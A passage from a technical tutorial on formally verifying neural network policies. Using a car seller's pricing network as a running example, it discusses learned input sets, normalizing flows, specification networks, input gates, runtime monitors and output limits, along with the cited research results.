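A generator that is accurate on the day of the proof can become inaccurate after deployment, for example if buyers discover that withdrawing a bid lowers the price. Running the verifier again would return the same proof, because neither network has changed. The change would show up only in new bargaining records, which the generator would fail to reproduce. Retraining the generator on those records would extend the declared set to the new tactic, but only after some buyers had used it.

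Like recorded examples, a learned generator makes more sense for inputs that the buyer doesn't control. Suppose that the policy also reads the seller's own photographs of the car, and lowers its ask when it detects rust. The seller could train a generator whose latent variables are the light, the camera angle and the amount of rust, leave the bids and the time in a box, and prove

f(G(**z**), t, x, y) ≥ r for every **z** in Z and every permitted t, x and y

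If the verifier finds that the ask drops below the threshold for a photograph taken at dusk, the seller can take that photograph and check whether the ask drops. The generator may still have missed some kinds of pictures, but buyers can't choose which picture the policy receives.

The argument fails if the policy also values the buyer's part-exchange car from photographs the buyer uploads, because the buyer can then send any file the program accepts, including one that no camera produced.

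## Density models and classifiers that decide which inputs count

A generator supplies inputs for a verifier to check, but it doesn't measure how unusual a given input is. Other learned models can be used to decide whether any given input belongs in the declared set. A density model scores how common the input is, and a classifier labels it as inside or outside the set.

Cordeiro and colleagues observe that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. A trained density model or classifier provides one, though that definition may be wrong.

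### A generator that also runs backwards

A *flow* is a generator F that a program can run in both directions. Every latent point **z** gives one input **x** = F(**z**), and every input comes from exactly one latent point, F⁻¹(**x**). The latent space must therefore have as many dimensions as the input. A flow can produce every input, including those no buyer has ever sent, whereas the clothing generator with two latent variables could produce only a small fraction of all possible pictures.

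Running the flow backwards also gives the density of any input, by the *change-of-variables formula*:

p(**x**) = p₀(F⁻¹(**x**)) · |det J(**x**)|

Here p₀ is the density of the latent distribution, and J(**x**) is the matrix of derivatives of F⁻¹ at **x**. Its determinant measures how much F⁻¹ stretches a small region around **x**. If F squeezes a latent region into half the area, the density doubles because the region's total probability stays the same.

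The invented generator of bids becomes a flow once its ReLU is gone:

x = 0.4 + 0.1z₁

y = x + 0.1 + 0.05z₂

As before, x is the previous bid and y the latest. Running the flow backwards gives z₁ = 10(x − 0.4) and z₂ = 20(y − x) − 2. The Jacobian determinant of this inverse is 10 × 20 = 200 everywhere. A buyer who goes from $12,500 to $12,750 maps to the latent point (0, 0), where the density is highest. This flow can also produce falling bids, so suppose about 7 percent of the buyers in the seller's records lowered a bid slightly.

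### Why the most typical inputs form a ball

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) presents a flow designed for verifiers. The declared set is an *upper density level set*, which contains every input whose density is above a cutoff. The user chooses the cutoff so that the set has probability q. With q = 0.99, the set contains the most typical 99 percent of inputs, according to the flow.

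For most flows this set has a complicated shape, because the stretching varies from place to place. Distance from the centre of the latent space is then a poor guide to how typical an input is. Suppose a flow with one latent variable leaves negative numbers unchanged and multiplies positive ones by 4, and the latent density is a *Laplace distribution*, which falls off as e^(−|z|) on both sides of 0. The latent point 0.5 is closer to the centre than −1, but its corresponding input has a density of 0.08, compared with 0.18 for −1, because the flow spreads out the probability around 0.5.

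If the determinant has the same value D everywhere, this can't happen. An input has p(**x**) > s exactly when its latent point has p₀(**z**) > s/D, so both spaces rank points in the same order. The most typical share q of inputs is therefore the image under F of the most typical share q of latent points. For independent Laplace variables, those latent points satisfy

|z₁| + |z₂| + … ≤ c

This region is a ball when distance is measured as the sum of absolute values, and with two variables it is a diamond. Its sides are flat, so a verifier that works with linear constraints can handle it exactly. The normal distribution, the usual choice for a flow, would give a round ball, which such a verifier can only approximate.

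Abu Zaid and colleagues keep the determinant constant by building the flow mainly from *additive coupling layers*. Each layer splits the input into two parts, leaves the first unchanged, and adds to the second an amount that a small ReLU network calculates from the first. Because this amount depends only on the unchanged part, subtracting it undoes the step, and the layer never changes the volume of a region. Other layers mix and rescale the coordinates by a fixed amount. The result is an ordinary ReLU network, which the seller can place in front of the policy like any other generator.

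For the bidding flow, the ball of radius c has probability 1 − (1 + c)e^(−c), so the ball of radius c = 6.64 contains the most typical 99 percent of bid pairs. The largest drop in this set is about $580, and the small policy's lowest ask in this set is $12,576. The seller therefore gets a proof that covers these bid pairs at any time before the deadline.

The seller can also check how large the ball can get before the proof fails. The policy keeps to its threshold up to a radius of 8.67, which covers the most typical 99.8 percent of inputs. This is an advantage over the ReLU generator, whose latent box would not have contained a withdrawn bid at any size.

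### Experiments with digits

In the 2024 version of the paper, Abu Zaid and colleagues checked whether a classifier of 10 × 10 pixel digits could label an image as 0 or 9 with low confidence. The verifier returned meaningless noise until they added the flow, which made it return images from the dense part of the learned distribution. These images are more useful for improving the classifier.

The level set in that experiment contained only 1 percent of what the flow would generate. The proofs used to test how the method scales covered only part of that level set.

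The final version, published in 2026, uses full-size digits of 28 × 28 pixels and a flow trained on zeros. Abu Zaid and colleagues asked whether a small classifier, with 91 percent accuracy, gives the same label to a generated zero and to every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel. One proof about the flow would replace a separate proof for each image. They compared the time for that single proof with the time that two verifiers, Marabou and α-CROWN, needed for separate images:

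| Allowed change per pixel | Result | Separate checks that take as long as one check with the flow |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.001 | Proof, in 3.7 seconds | about 170 with Marabou, 160 with α-CROWN |
| ε = 0.1 | Counterexample | about 23 with Marabou, 7 with α-CROWN |

The standard collection has about 1,000 test images of each digit, so Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the method could become worthwhile after a fifth of them. However, the 3.7 seconds are for a small box that contains less than 1 percent of the level set. They used the box because Marabou behaved erratically when they combined several networks, and its outputs differed from those of the standard software for running them. They acknowledge that the run times may be optimistic. The permitted change was also tiny, since ε = 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring shades of grey.

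Before trusting a level set, the seller needs to know whether the flow learned the right distribution. Abu Zaid and colleagues run real digits backwards through the flow and apply two tests to the resulting latent points. The first checks whether the points lie at the right distances from the centre. The share of real images within a given distance differed from the predicted share by at most 4 percentage points for zeros and 13 for ones. Only two of the ten digits passed at the usual 5 percent significance level.

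That is still far better than the older flow MACow, whose largest difference was between 50 and 100 points. A difference of 100 means that at some radius the flow predicted nearly all of the data would be inside the ball when none was, or the reverse. A seller who skipped this test could declare "the most typical 99 percent" as the input set and get a set that contains no real negotiations.

The second test checks whether the points are spread evenly in all directions, and none of the models passed it. Abu Zaid and colleagues infer that the level sets contain the true ones and probably some unrealistic images. They seem right about the unrealistic images, since parts of the ball contain no data. It is less certain that the level sets contain the true ones, because a ball that holds 90 percent of the real images need not hold the most typical 90 percent.

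The seller can correct the radius by enlarging or shrinking the ball until it holds the desired share of held-back records. After this correction, the percentage describes past buyers and means the same as coverage did for balls around recorded inputs. (The paper says a proof over the level set for q covers a share 1 − q of the data, but the poster by Abu Zaid and colleagues gives q, which agrees with their definition.)

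### What "typical" means to a buyer who wants a discount

The buyer's bids of $13,250 and then $11,750 map to the latent point (3, −14), at a distance of 17 from the centre. Under the bidding flow, fewer than one pair of bids in a million is that unusual. Across all pairs of bids at the deadline, only about one in 11,600 would break the threshold by accident. If buyers bid without regard to the policy's weaknesses, the seller could ignore the problem.

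These odds, like the coverage of past sales, set no limit on a buyer who knows about the weakness and gains by being untypical.

In principle, the right distribution of "typical" inputs would come from buyers who are trying to exploit the policy, but that distribution depends on the policy. To predict what these buyers would do, the seller must first find the bids that lower the price the most, and searching for those bids over everything a buyer can send is the original verification problem.

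The score also depends on the encoding. Suppose bids of $1,000 and $10,000 have the same density when recorded in dollars. If the program records the logarithm of each bid instead, the change-of-variables formula multiplies each density by the bid, and $10,000 becomes ten times as dense as $1,000. The "most typical 99 percent" can then contain different negotiations, although the buyers and their bids are the same. An engineer who puts an input on a log scale to make training easier probably doesn't expect to change what the proof covers.

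Abu Zaid and colleagues also allow the opposite set, which contains the least typical inputs. A cautious seller could verify both sets. If both proofs succeed, they cover every input, so the seller gets the same guarantee as from verifying the whole range of inputs without the flow.

A flow is more useful for sorting counterexamples. Suppose the verifier finds one among the most typical half of inputs and another that fewer than one buyer in a million would produce by accident. The seller needs to fix both, but it makes sense to start with the first, because it is probably costing the seller money every week, while the second will cost nothing until somebody finds it.

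### Letting a second network set the condition

A classifier can define the declared set more directly. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from a rule for a self-driving car, which must slow down whenever a stop sign is in view. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels contain a stop sign, so they train a second network, g, to recognise one. The property becomes

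if g(**x**) = "yes", then f(**x**) = "decelerate"

They call g a *specification network*. For the seller, g would judge whether an input is a real negotiation, and the property would be

if g(**x**) = "yes", then f(**x**) ≥ r

The declared set is every input that g accepts, so nobody has to list these inputs or define a geometric region around them. The verifier translates both networks into arithmetic and looks for an **x** that satisfies both g(**x**) = "yes" and f(**x**) < r. This makes the problem larger, since the verifier has to split the ReLUs of g as well as those of f.

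In 2022 this also required changing the software, so Xie and colleagues modified Marabou to accept several networks in one query. According to Roy and colleagues, the first version of the shared query language allowed only one network with one input and one output, so users first had to merge their networks into a single file. Version 2.0 was meant to make this merging unnecessary.

In a second form of the test, g is an *autoencoder*, which compresses and rebuilds its input as a VAE does. An autoencoder tends to rebuild familiar inputs well and strange ones badly, so a small error counts as membership:

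if d(**x**, g(**x**)) ≤ ε, then f must satisfy the property at **x**

Here d is the largest difference in any coordinate, and ε sets how strict the test is.

### The 2,200 tasks

Xie and colleagues tried three properties on handwritten digits and on ten kinds of German traffic sign:

1. If g recognises a certain digit or sign, f gives the image that label.
2. If an autoencoder rebuilds the image well and f gives it a certain label, f is confident in that label.
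3. Two networks with different designs give nearly the same outputs for every input.

With five repetitions, this made 2,200 verification tasks. The test was less varied than one might expect from that number, because 2,000 of the tasks checked the second property with different values of ε and of the required confidence.

The networks were very small even by 2022 standards. For the second property, the classifier and the autoencoder each had a single hidden layer of 10 neurons, and the digits were shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. The largest networks had three layers of 35 neurons.

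On the digits, the tool found a counterexample for every benchmark except one, where it ran out of time. On the traffic signs, it proved the first property for every network and always found counterexamples to the other two. That makes 50 proofs out of 2,200 tasks. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, so the number of failures isn't surprising. They attribute the proofs to the low resolution of the traffic signs.

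A proof of the form "if g accepts, then …" would also succeed if g never accepted anything. A seller can rule this out by using the verifier to find an input that g accepts. Checking that g accepts nearly all of the held-back records would be better.

To see whether the autoencoder improved the counterexamples, Xie and colleagues removed it from the second property and reran the verifier. The counterexamples were then often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The researchers show two counterexamples found with the autoencoder that look more meaningful, but they do not report how many looked that way.

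The third property could be useful to a seller who has retrained a verified policy. If the old policy's asking price is never below 0.5 and the new policy's is always within 0.1 of it, the new asking price is never below 0.4. However, no pair of networks in the experiment had outputs that were close enough, and a retrained policy may differ from the old one by far more than 0.1 on unusual inputs where both are safe.

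### How a learned test fails

An autoencoder for bids is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that every buyer in the records raised the bid by $250, so that y = x + 0.1. The autoencoder compresses each pair to its average, m = (x + y)/2, and rebuilds it as

x′ = m − 0.05, y′ = m + 0.05

This reproduces every recorded pair exactly, and for any other pair the error is |y − x − 0.1|/2. With ε = 0.05, the test accepts a pair if the latest bid is between $0 and $500 above the previous one.

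The test makes two kinds of mistake. It accepts a buyer who goes from $2,511,500 to $2,511,750, because that pair of bids has an error of zero. No record resembles this pair, and the seller would have accepted the first bid. The test also rejects a buyer who drops from $13,250 to $11,750, because that pair has an error of 0.35. The verifier then proves that the small policy never sets a price below $12,750 on the accepted inputs. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover the buyer who lowers the bid, and that buyer still gets the car for $12,300.

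The first kind of mistake produces spurious counterexamples, and it matters more in verification than ordinary testing would suggest. Suppose that g wrongly accepts one impossible input in a million. A test on 10,000 random impossible inputs would have a 99 percent chance of finding no mistakes. But the verifier searches for any input that g accepts and on which f fails, so if the policy behaves badly on impossible inputs, the search leads to the ones that g wrongly accepts. The counterexamples to Xie and colleagues' first property are ambiguous in this way, because each is an array of pixels on which two networks disagree, and either network could be wrong.

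The second kind of mistake, rejecting a real situation, leaves that situation unchecked. The condition "if g accepts" is false there, so the property holds whatever the policy does. Testing g on old records may not reveal this mistake, since g can accept every recorded buyer and still reject the next one.

The seller can reduce the first kind of mistake by adding ordinary limits, such as the range of bids that the web form accepts. Making g stricter also reduces it, but increases the second kind. For a price threshold, the second kind is much more serious, so the seller should prefer a test that accepts too many inputs to one that accepts too few. The most lenient test accepts every input the software can deliver, in which case a plain box can replace the second network.

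As with a learned generator, the guarantee is only as reliable as g, the network in the specification. Verifying g first would help only if we could state exactly which inputs it should accept, and then we could use that statement as the specification instead of g.

### Separate data and official networks

Xie and colleagues suggest three ways to obtain a good specification network. The first is to train it on data other than the policy's training data, preferably with a different design and training settings, to avoid systematic errors.

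This helps when the two networks would otherwise make mistakes on the same inputs. Suppose the policy fails in 1 percent of situations and g wrongly rejects 1 percent. If their mistakes are independent, only one situation in 10,000 is both unsafe and unchecked. If both networks learned from the same records and are weak on the same unusual bids, as many as one in 100 could be.

But a buyer looking for a discount needs just one of those situations. Separate data can also leave out the same situations as the original data. For example, two halves of the same sales records would both leave out a tactic that no buyer had tried. Records from a different seller, or from people paid to attack a policy, would be more independent.

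The second suggestion is a public collection of specification networks. The third is for regulators or testing bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, to provide reference networks. Either would take the choice of g away from the seller, who might otherwise try several and report the one that gives a proof. A buyer also has more reason to believe a proof that uses a definition the seller didn't write.

This seems practical for stop signs, because every car on German roads meets the same signs, but negotiations are less uniform. One seller's policy might take two bids and the time as input, while another's takes the last ten bids and its own earlier asks, and a reference network made for one can't process the other's inputs. The regulator would need a reference network for each encoding, or a common format for negotiations. Publishing the network also exposes its mistakes. A seller could train a policy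 to behave well only on inputs the network accepts, and a buyer could search for bids it rejects.

A regulator who cares about price thresholds can write a one-sentence rule, with no network, requiring the threshold to hold for every input the seller's software accepts. Specification networks make more sense for rules that depend on something hard to define. For example, a dealer that takes part-exchange cars might require that the policy never offer more than $500 if the photograph shows a crashed car. Inequalities on pixels can't define "crashed", so the dealer has little choice but to train a network to recognise it. If that network fails to recognise a crashed car, an overpayment for it could go unchecked.

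### Writing the requirement in plain language

A language model can also help to write the declared set, instead of deciding membership itself. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, turn an English requirement into a query in five steps:

1. A language model extracts what should change and how, for example "beak" and "remove" from "the bird is classified correctly even if its beak is missing".
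2. A detector finds the beak in a particular photograph and draws a box around it.
3. The user approves or rejects the box.
4. A program writes the numerical constraints, which let the pixels inside the box vary.
5. An ordinary verifier answers the query.

If the input is a table, the second step is only a lookup, because "age" always refers to the same column. Elboher and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs and on a table of German credit applications, using Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5 Mini as the language models. They checked the results by hand:

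| Step | Credit applications | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the feature or object | 98% | 85–98% |
| Extract the action | 98–100% | 95–98% |
| Find it in the input | 100% | 23–55% |

The last figure for birds depends on the settings. The best single setting found the right region in 55 percent of cases, and at least one setting did in 83 percent. A user could reach 83 percent only by knowing which setting was right for each case.

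A policy that reads bids, dates and yes/no fields resembles the credit table, so the low figures for photographs don't apply to it. The seller should expect accuracy closer to the 98 percent for extracting the feature than to the 100 percent, which measures whether a program can look up a named column. If each requirement has a 98 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a list of 30 has a 45 percent chance of at least one error. Newer language models would probably do better.

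The credit test was also easier than a seller's task. The language model had to choose among seven columns and three actions: increase, decrease and change. Its answer couldn't include a number, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can translate "any bid from $0 to $20,000" correctly. In their introduction, Elboher and colleagues translate "applicants younger than 50" as an age of at most 50, which also includes people who are exactly 50. The mistake is harmless here because it makes the set too wide, but the opposite mistake would leave some people out.

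They say that the method keeps the verifier's soundness and completeness. This is true for the query that the verifier receives, but if the translation is wrong, the verifier's sound answer is to a different question from the one the user meant to ask.

The method also needs a concrete example to start from, so it can't yet express "all bargaining situations". Suppose the seller writes, "The price must stay above $12,500 whatever the buyer offers", and supplies a recorded negotiation in which the buyer raised the bid from $12,250 to $12,500 at the deadline. The language model might extract "latest bid" and "change". The query would then fix the previous bid at $12,250 and let the latest bid range from $11,500 to $14,000. The small policy's lowest ask over this set is $12,525, so the verifier reports success.

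The seller would probably read this as a guarantee about every buyer, but it covers only buyers whose previous bid was $12,250. The seller could catch the mistake during Elboher and colleagues' approval step if the program showed the final constraints in dollars, including the values that stay fixed, because a sales manager would question the condition "The previous bid is exactly $12,250."

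## Rejecting undeclared inputs, or limiting the output instead

A sales manager who finds a gap in the declared set can program the policy to answer only inputs inside the set, rather than widen it. If the set omits buyers who withdraw a high bid at the deadline, a buyer who does so gets no price.

### The input gate

An *input gate* is a test that the program runs before it uses the network:

if **x** is in X, ask for f(**x**); otherwise, make no offer

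Suppose a verifier has proved that f(**x**) ≥ r for every **x** in X. Then, for any deliverable input:

1. If **x** is in X, the ask is f(**x**), which is at least r.
2. If **x** is not in X, the program makes no offer, so it doesn't offer less than r.

For the small policy with y as the latest bid, X could be the part of the box where x ≤ y. In that region, the ask never falls below $12,750. The buyer who used to get an ask of $12,300 by withdrawing a high bid now gets no ask.

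The gate also removes much of the embedding gap, because if a situation was forgotten, the seller now loses a sale but a fixed threshold can't be broken. It catches some bugs too. For example, a gate that checks the invariant "the last ask was at least 0.4" would stop the $11,700 ask that followed a dropped connection.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built from language models, similarly calls for a fallback planned in advance, because running such an agent outside its certified domain voids every guarantee that depends on that domain.

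### The cost of testing membership

The program has to run the test on every message, and the cost depends on how the seller described the set:

| Declared set | Test for each input |
|---|---|
| Box | Two comparisons per coordinate |
| Polytope, A**x** ≤ **b** | One weighted sum and one comparison per inequality |
| Balls around N records | Up to N box tests |
| Neural activation pattern | Run the policy and compare its neurons with the lists |
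| Inputs a specification network accepts | Run that network once |
| Level set of a flow | Run the flow backwards and add up the absolute latent values |
| Everything a decoder can produce | Search for a latent point that gives this input |

Only the last test is hard. To check whether a decoder G can produce **x**, the program has to determine whether Z contains a latent point **z** with G(**z**) = **x**. This verification query about G takes exponential time in the worst case. A decoder with two latent variables would also almost never match ten real bids exactly, so the gate needs a tolerance η, and the proof has to cover the same tolerance.

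As a shortcut, the program can use a variational autoencoder's encoder to suggest a **z**, then check that **z** lies in Z and that G(**z**) is within η of **x** in every coordinate. If both checks succeed, the input belongs to the set, however bad the encoder is. If either fails, some other latent point might have worked, so the gate may refuse inputs that the proof covers, which can lose sales but can't violate the threshold.

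Testing whether an input belongs to a set takes more arithmetic when the set is built from records. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped function around each recorded state and accept an input if the combined score is high enough. One of their two aircraft collision-avoidance datasets has 622,110 records, and the basic test uses all of them. A computer can do this in well under a second, which is fast enough for selling a car. Verification may still be hard, because bell-shaped functions aren't linear and a verifier that accepts only linear constraints can't use this set directly. The seller would have to prove the property over a larger polytope that contains the set, and have the gate accept only the inputs in the set.

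### Monitors for the assumptions of a proof

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, combined a proof with a monitor for an Audi network that reads camera images and suggests where a car should go next. They ran the network on its training images, recorded the range of each neuron in a late layer, and verified only the layers after it, so they didn't have to describe the possible images. If a neuron had stayed between −0.1 and 0.6, they assumed in the proof that it always would, and a monitor on the car would warn when it didn't. These ranges were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons, which narrowed the set of allowed values from a box to a smaller polytope.

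They proved that when the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left, but they couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight. A second network classified images by whether they showed a bend, and if it misses a share γ of cases, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. For some other features, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than chance, probably because the late layers had discarded that information.

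*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that a proof of this kind holds only if the neurons stay within the monitored bounds. If they leave those bounds, the car seller needs the program to stop the offer before the buyer sees it, not just issue a warning.

A newer robot controller more closely resembles the seller's gate. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026), a large model reads images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network. The small network also reads distance sensors or the robot's position, and it chooses the action. A tool certifies part of the small network's input space for every value the large model could send. Actions go through unchanged in the certified part, and elsewhere a *shield* checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

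| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Actions replaced | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The shielded robots had no safety violations in these tests, compared with up to 2.7 percent without the shield. But in the third row, replacing about one action in 90 coincided with a 12-percentage-point drop in the success rate. The certified share was also a poor predictor of how often the shield acted, because that frequency depends on where the robot goes. In a negotiation, the frequency would depend largely on the buyer.

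A seller could copy this design, with a language model reading the messages and a small network setting the price. Corsi and colleagues aimed for at most 0.5 percent of the certified region to be unsafe, with 99.99 percent confidence. The seller would need a stricter certificate, because a buyer could search for the unsafe inputs, which a robot may never encounter.

Other monitors estimate whether a proof still applies. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes monitoring each assumption separately and combining the results into one probability. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a statistical test that checks during operation whether a learned safety certificate still holds. Such tests could tell a seller that the market has changed, but they need evidence, and the first few buyers to exploit a gap would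 supply it at the seller's expense. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) avoids waiting for this evidence by rechecking the certificate during operation over the states the system could reach next.

### What refusal costs

Gates and monitors often reject inputs that the network would have handled well. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) put three monitors around a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The network made errors on 20.2 percent of the test images. The monitors together caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected another 31.1 percent of the images, all of which the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use.

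The refusal rate can also be low on recorded data but much higher elsewhere. Christensen and colleagues set their test to exclude about 10 percent of states like the recorded ones. On a wider sample from the known operating range, it excluded 41 percent for one aircraft system and 54 percent for the other, because the records included no states from large parts of that range.

The car seller would refuse the buyer who finds rust and lowers the bid. If the policy reads the last ten bids and X requires that bids never fall, one lower bid causes refusals for nine rounds, until the earlier, higher bid drops out of the input. At the deadline, a refusal ends the negotiation. If the buyer would have paid up to $13,500, the seller gives up a possible gain of up to $1,000 to avoid a loss of $200.

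A buyer can also trigger refusals on purpose. If refused negotiations go to a salesperson, whom the proof doesn't cover, a buyer who expects a better deal from a person only has to lower the bid by a dollar. Slight changes can also trigger a learned monitor. When Dario and colleagues added the mildest level of random noise to their images, the monitor for unusual images rejected over 99 percent of them, including many that the network could still recognize.

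Refusing an input can even break the promise. Suppose the seller promises a utility of at least 0.3, but the outcome without a deal, like the meal in the freezer, is worth only 0.2. Every refusal that ends the negotiation then falls short of the promise, and the second line of the proof fails.

The seller can often avoid refusing by repeating the last ask. If the opening ask is at least r, every repeated ask is also at least r, so the proof still holds. A fixed fallback price is riskier because if it were $12,900 while the policy was asking for $13,200, buyers would have a reason to send undeclared inputs.

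Another option is to return the message and ask for a corrected one, as Albayaydh and Zhao's program does. In their trials with a fixed message format, all 30 negotiations ended in agreement for both language models, with or without this check. Returning messages therefore didn't prevent any agreements, although neither side was trying to abuse the check.

If the inputs are few enough to list, the seller doesn't need to refuse any. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a lookup table that stores the correct answer for every input on which a network fails. With 4,000 combinations of bids and rounds, a seller could build one in minutes.

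The gate itself can fail, so someone has to plan for that whichever fallback the seller chooses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording, for each monitored assumption, the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who resolves the problem. It also lists stale data and service interruptions among the ways monitors fail. If the gate crashes, the program should hold its price rather than pass the input to the network unchecked.

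### Limiting the output

All this work on input sets may seem unnecessary, because the program could simply ask for

max(f(**x**), r)

This is at least r for every input, including nonsense, and it needs no declared set or verifier. For a single price and a fixed threshold, the objection is correct. A seller who only wants to avoid asking for less than $12,500 should add this line and a rule against accepting lower bids.

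The same idea works for several outputs. For one linear limit, **a**·**y** ≤ b, Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give the closest permitted output to the network's own output **f**:

**y** = **f** − **a** · max(0, **a**·**f** − b) / ‖**a**‖²

With one output, a = −1 and b = −r, this becomes f + max(0, r − f), which is max(f, r). Suppose the network outputs a price and a delivery discount, and the price minus the discount must be at least $12,500. If it outputs $12,600 and $300, the difference is $12,300, which is $200 too low. The formula raises the price by $100 and cuts the discount by $100. Min and Azizan train the network with this layer attached and prove that the resulting network can still approximate any continuous function that satisfies the limits.

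An output limit doesn't stop buyers from exploiting the policy above the threshold. The buyer who withdraws a high bid now pays $12,500, while a buyer who keeps their bid and waits until the deadline pays $12,750. For this policy, the seller could raise the limit to $12,750. But if a policy has good reasons to ask for less in some situations, no single limit can block every trick and still allow every sensible concession.

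In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of sales between AI agents, the seller's limit is the wholesale cost, which the buyer doesn't know. The program can enforce this limit by using max(f(**x**), c), where c is the cost from the seller's own records. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a monitor depends on the correctness of the representation it reads. Here, a cost entered as $1,250 instead of $12,500 would make the limit useless. If a network estimates the cost, for example from a buyer's photographs of a part-exchange car, the seller needs a proof that the estimate is never too low for any photographs in a declared set.

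Limits can also conflict. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) enforces any number of linear limits that change with the input, but only if at least one output satisfies them all. Suppose the seller has asked for $12,700 and promised never to raise an ask, and then another buyer offers $13,000 by phone. No price satisfies both the promise, which limits the ask to at most $12,700, and a rule that the ask must be at least the $13,000 offer.

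Freight brokers have a similar problem when their target price changes during a negotiation. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, say that carriers see a withdrawn offer as bad faith. Their formula therefore resolves the conflict in advance by keeping the last offer, even if it is now above the target.

**Free text.** Agents like those Zhang and colleagues tested send a message along with each price. A program can raise the price to r, but it has no similar operation for the message. Nguyen and colleagues let a formula choose every price and use a language model only to put it into words. In simulations, this did about as well as a 20-billion-parameter language model that chose its own prices. The model that writes the message could still get the number wrong. To deal with this, the seller can use fixed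 templates or state that only typed prices are binding. Otherwise, the program has to recognise every sentence that commits the seller to a price, and someone has to specify the set of sentences on which that test is reliable.

**Responses to threats.** A seller might promise that threats never lower the ask. This promise compares two inputs, so an ordinary price limit doesn't enforce it. The policy could go from $13,250 to $12,600 after a threat without breaking a limit of $12,500. If a yes/no field d records the threat, the program can run the network twice and ask for

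max(f(**x**, d), f(**x**, 0))

For every **x**, the ask after a threat is then never lower than the ask for the same input without the threat. But real threats rarely come in a separate field. "Go down to $12,600 or I'll buy the one across the street" may be a threat, useful information about a competing car, or both. Somebody has to define which messages count as threats, and that definition is another declared set.

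**Visible weights, hidden program.** Suppose the buyer can inspect the network's weights but not the program around it. The buyer can verify f but has only the seller's word that the program limits the price, so the limit does little to discourage holding out. The seller can move it into the network as a last layer:

r + max(0, f(**x**) − r)

Anyone who reads this layer can see that the output never falls below r. An input gate is harder to move into the network, because a ReLU network's output is continuous and can't jump from a price to a refusal. The network could have a second output that is positive outside X, but the surrounding program would have to act on it. In both cases, the buyer needs evidence that the seller runs this network and sends its output unchanged.

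### Who chooses the set

The party that wants to look firm usually chooses X, and it can leave out exactly the situations in which its policy gives way. Take a seller who announces a proof that the policy never asks for less than $12,900, or 0.56, and uses

ask = 0.8 − 0.2t − 16·max(0, t − 0.99)

If X contains only times up to t = 0.99, the lowest ask is $13,005 and the proof is valid, covering the first 99 percent of the time before the deadline. In the last 1 percent (six seconds of a ten-minute negotiation), the ask falls to $12,600. The seller still makes a profit and hopes the proof has discouraged most buyers from waiting.

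This bluff works only if buyers don't see the set or can't understand it. A buyer who reads "The proof stops six seconds before the deadline" knows when to bid. The seller could hide the same omission among the thousands of weights of a specification network that rejects inputs from the last six seconds. A seller with no gaps to hide has good reason to publish a readable set, so buyers should be suspicious of one who publishes an unreadable set or none.

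Publishing an incomplete set hurts an honest seller too, because it shows buyers where to look for weaknesses. A gate reduces this problem, because a buyer who learns that the set excludes withdrawn bids gains little if withdrawing one only leads to a refusal or a repeated price.

To check the seller's claim, a buyer would need:

- the declared set in dollars, dates and bids, including any values that it holds fixed
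- the encoding that turns messages into the network's inputs
- the exact property, including whether it covers acceptances, discounts and extras
- the network, and evidence that the seller is running this version
- the proof in a form that the buyer can check, or the means to run the verifier again
- the surrounding program, including what it does with inputs outside the set and who can override it
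- notice of any change to these items during the negotiation

If the seller hands over the network, a buyer could run a verifier on it to find the lowest ask and the bids that lead to it. The seller could instead let an inspector whom both sides trust check everything on the list and publish only the input set, the property and the result.
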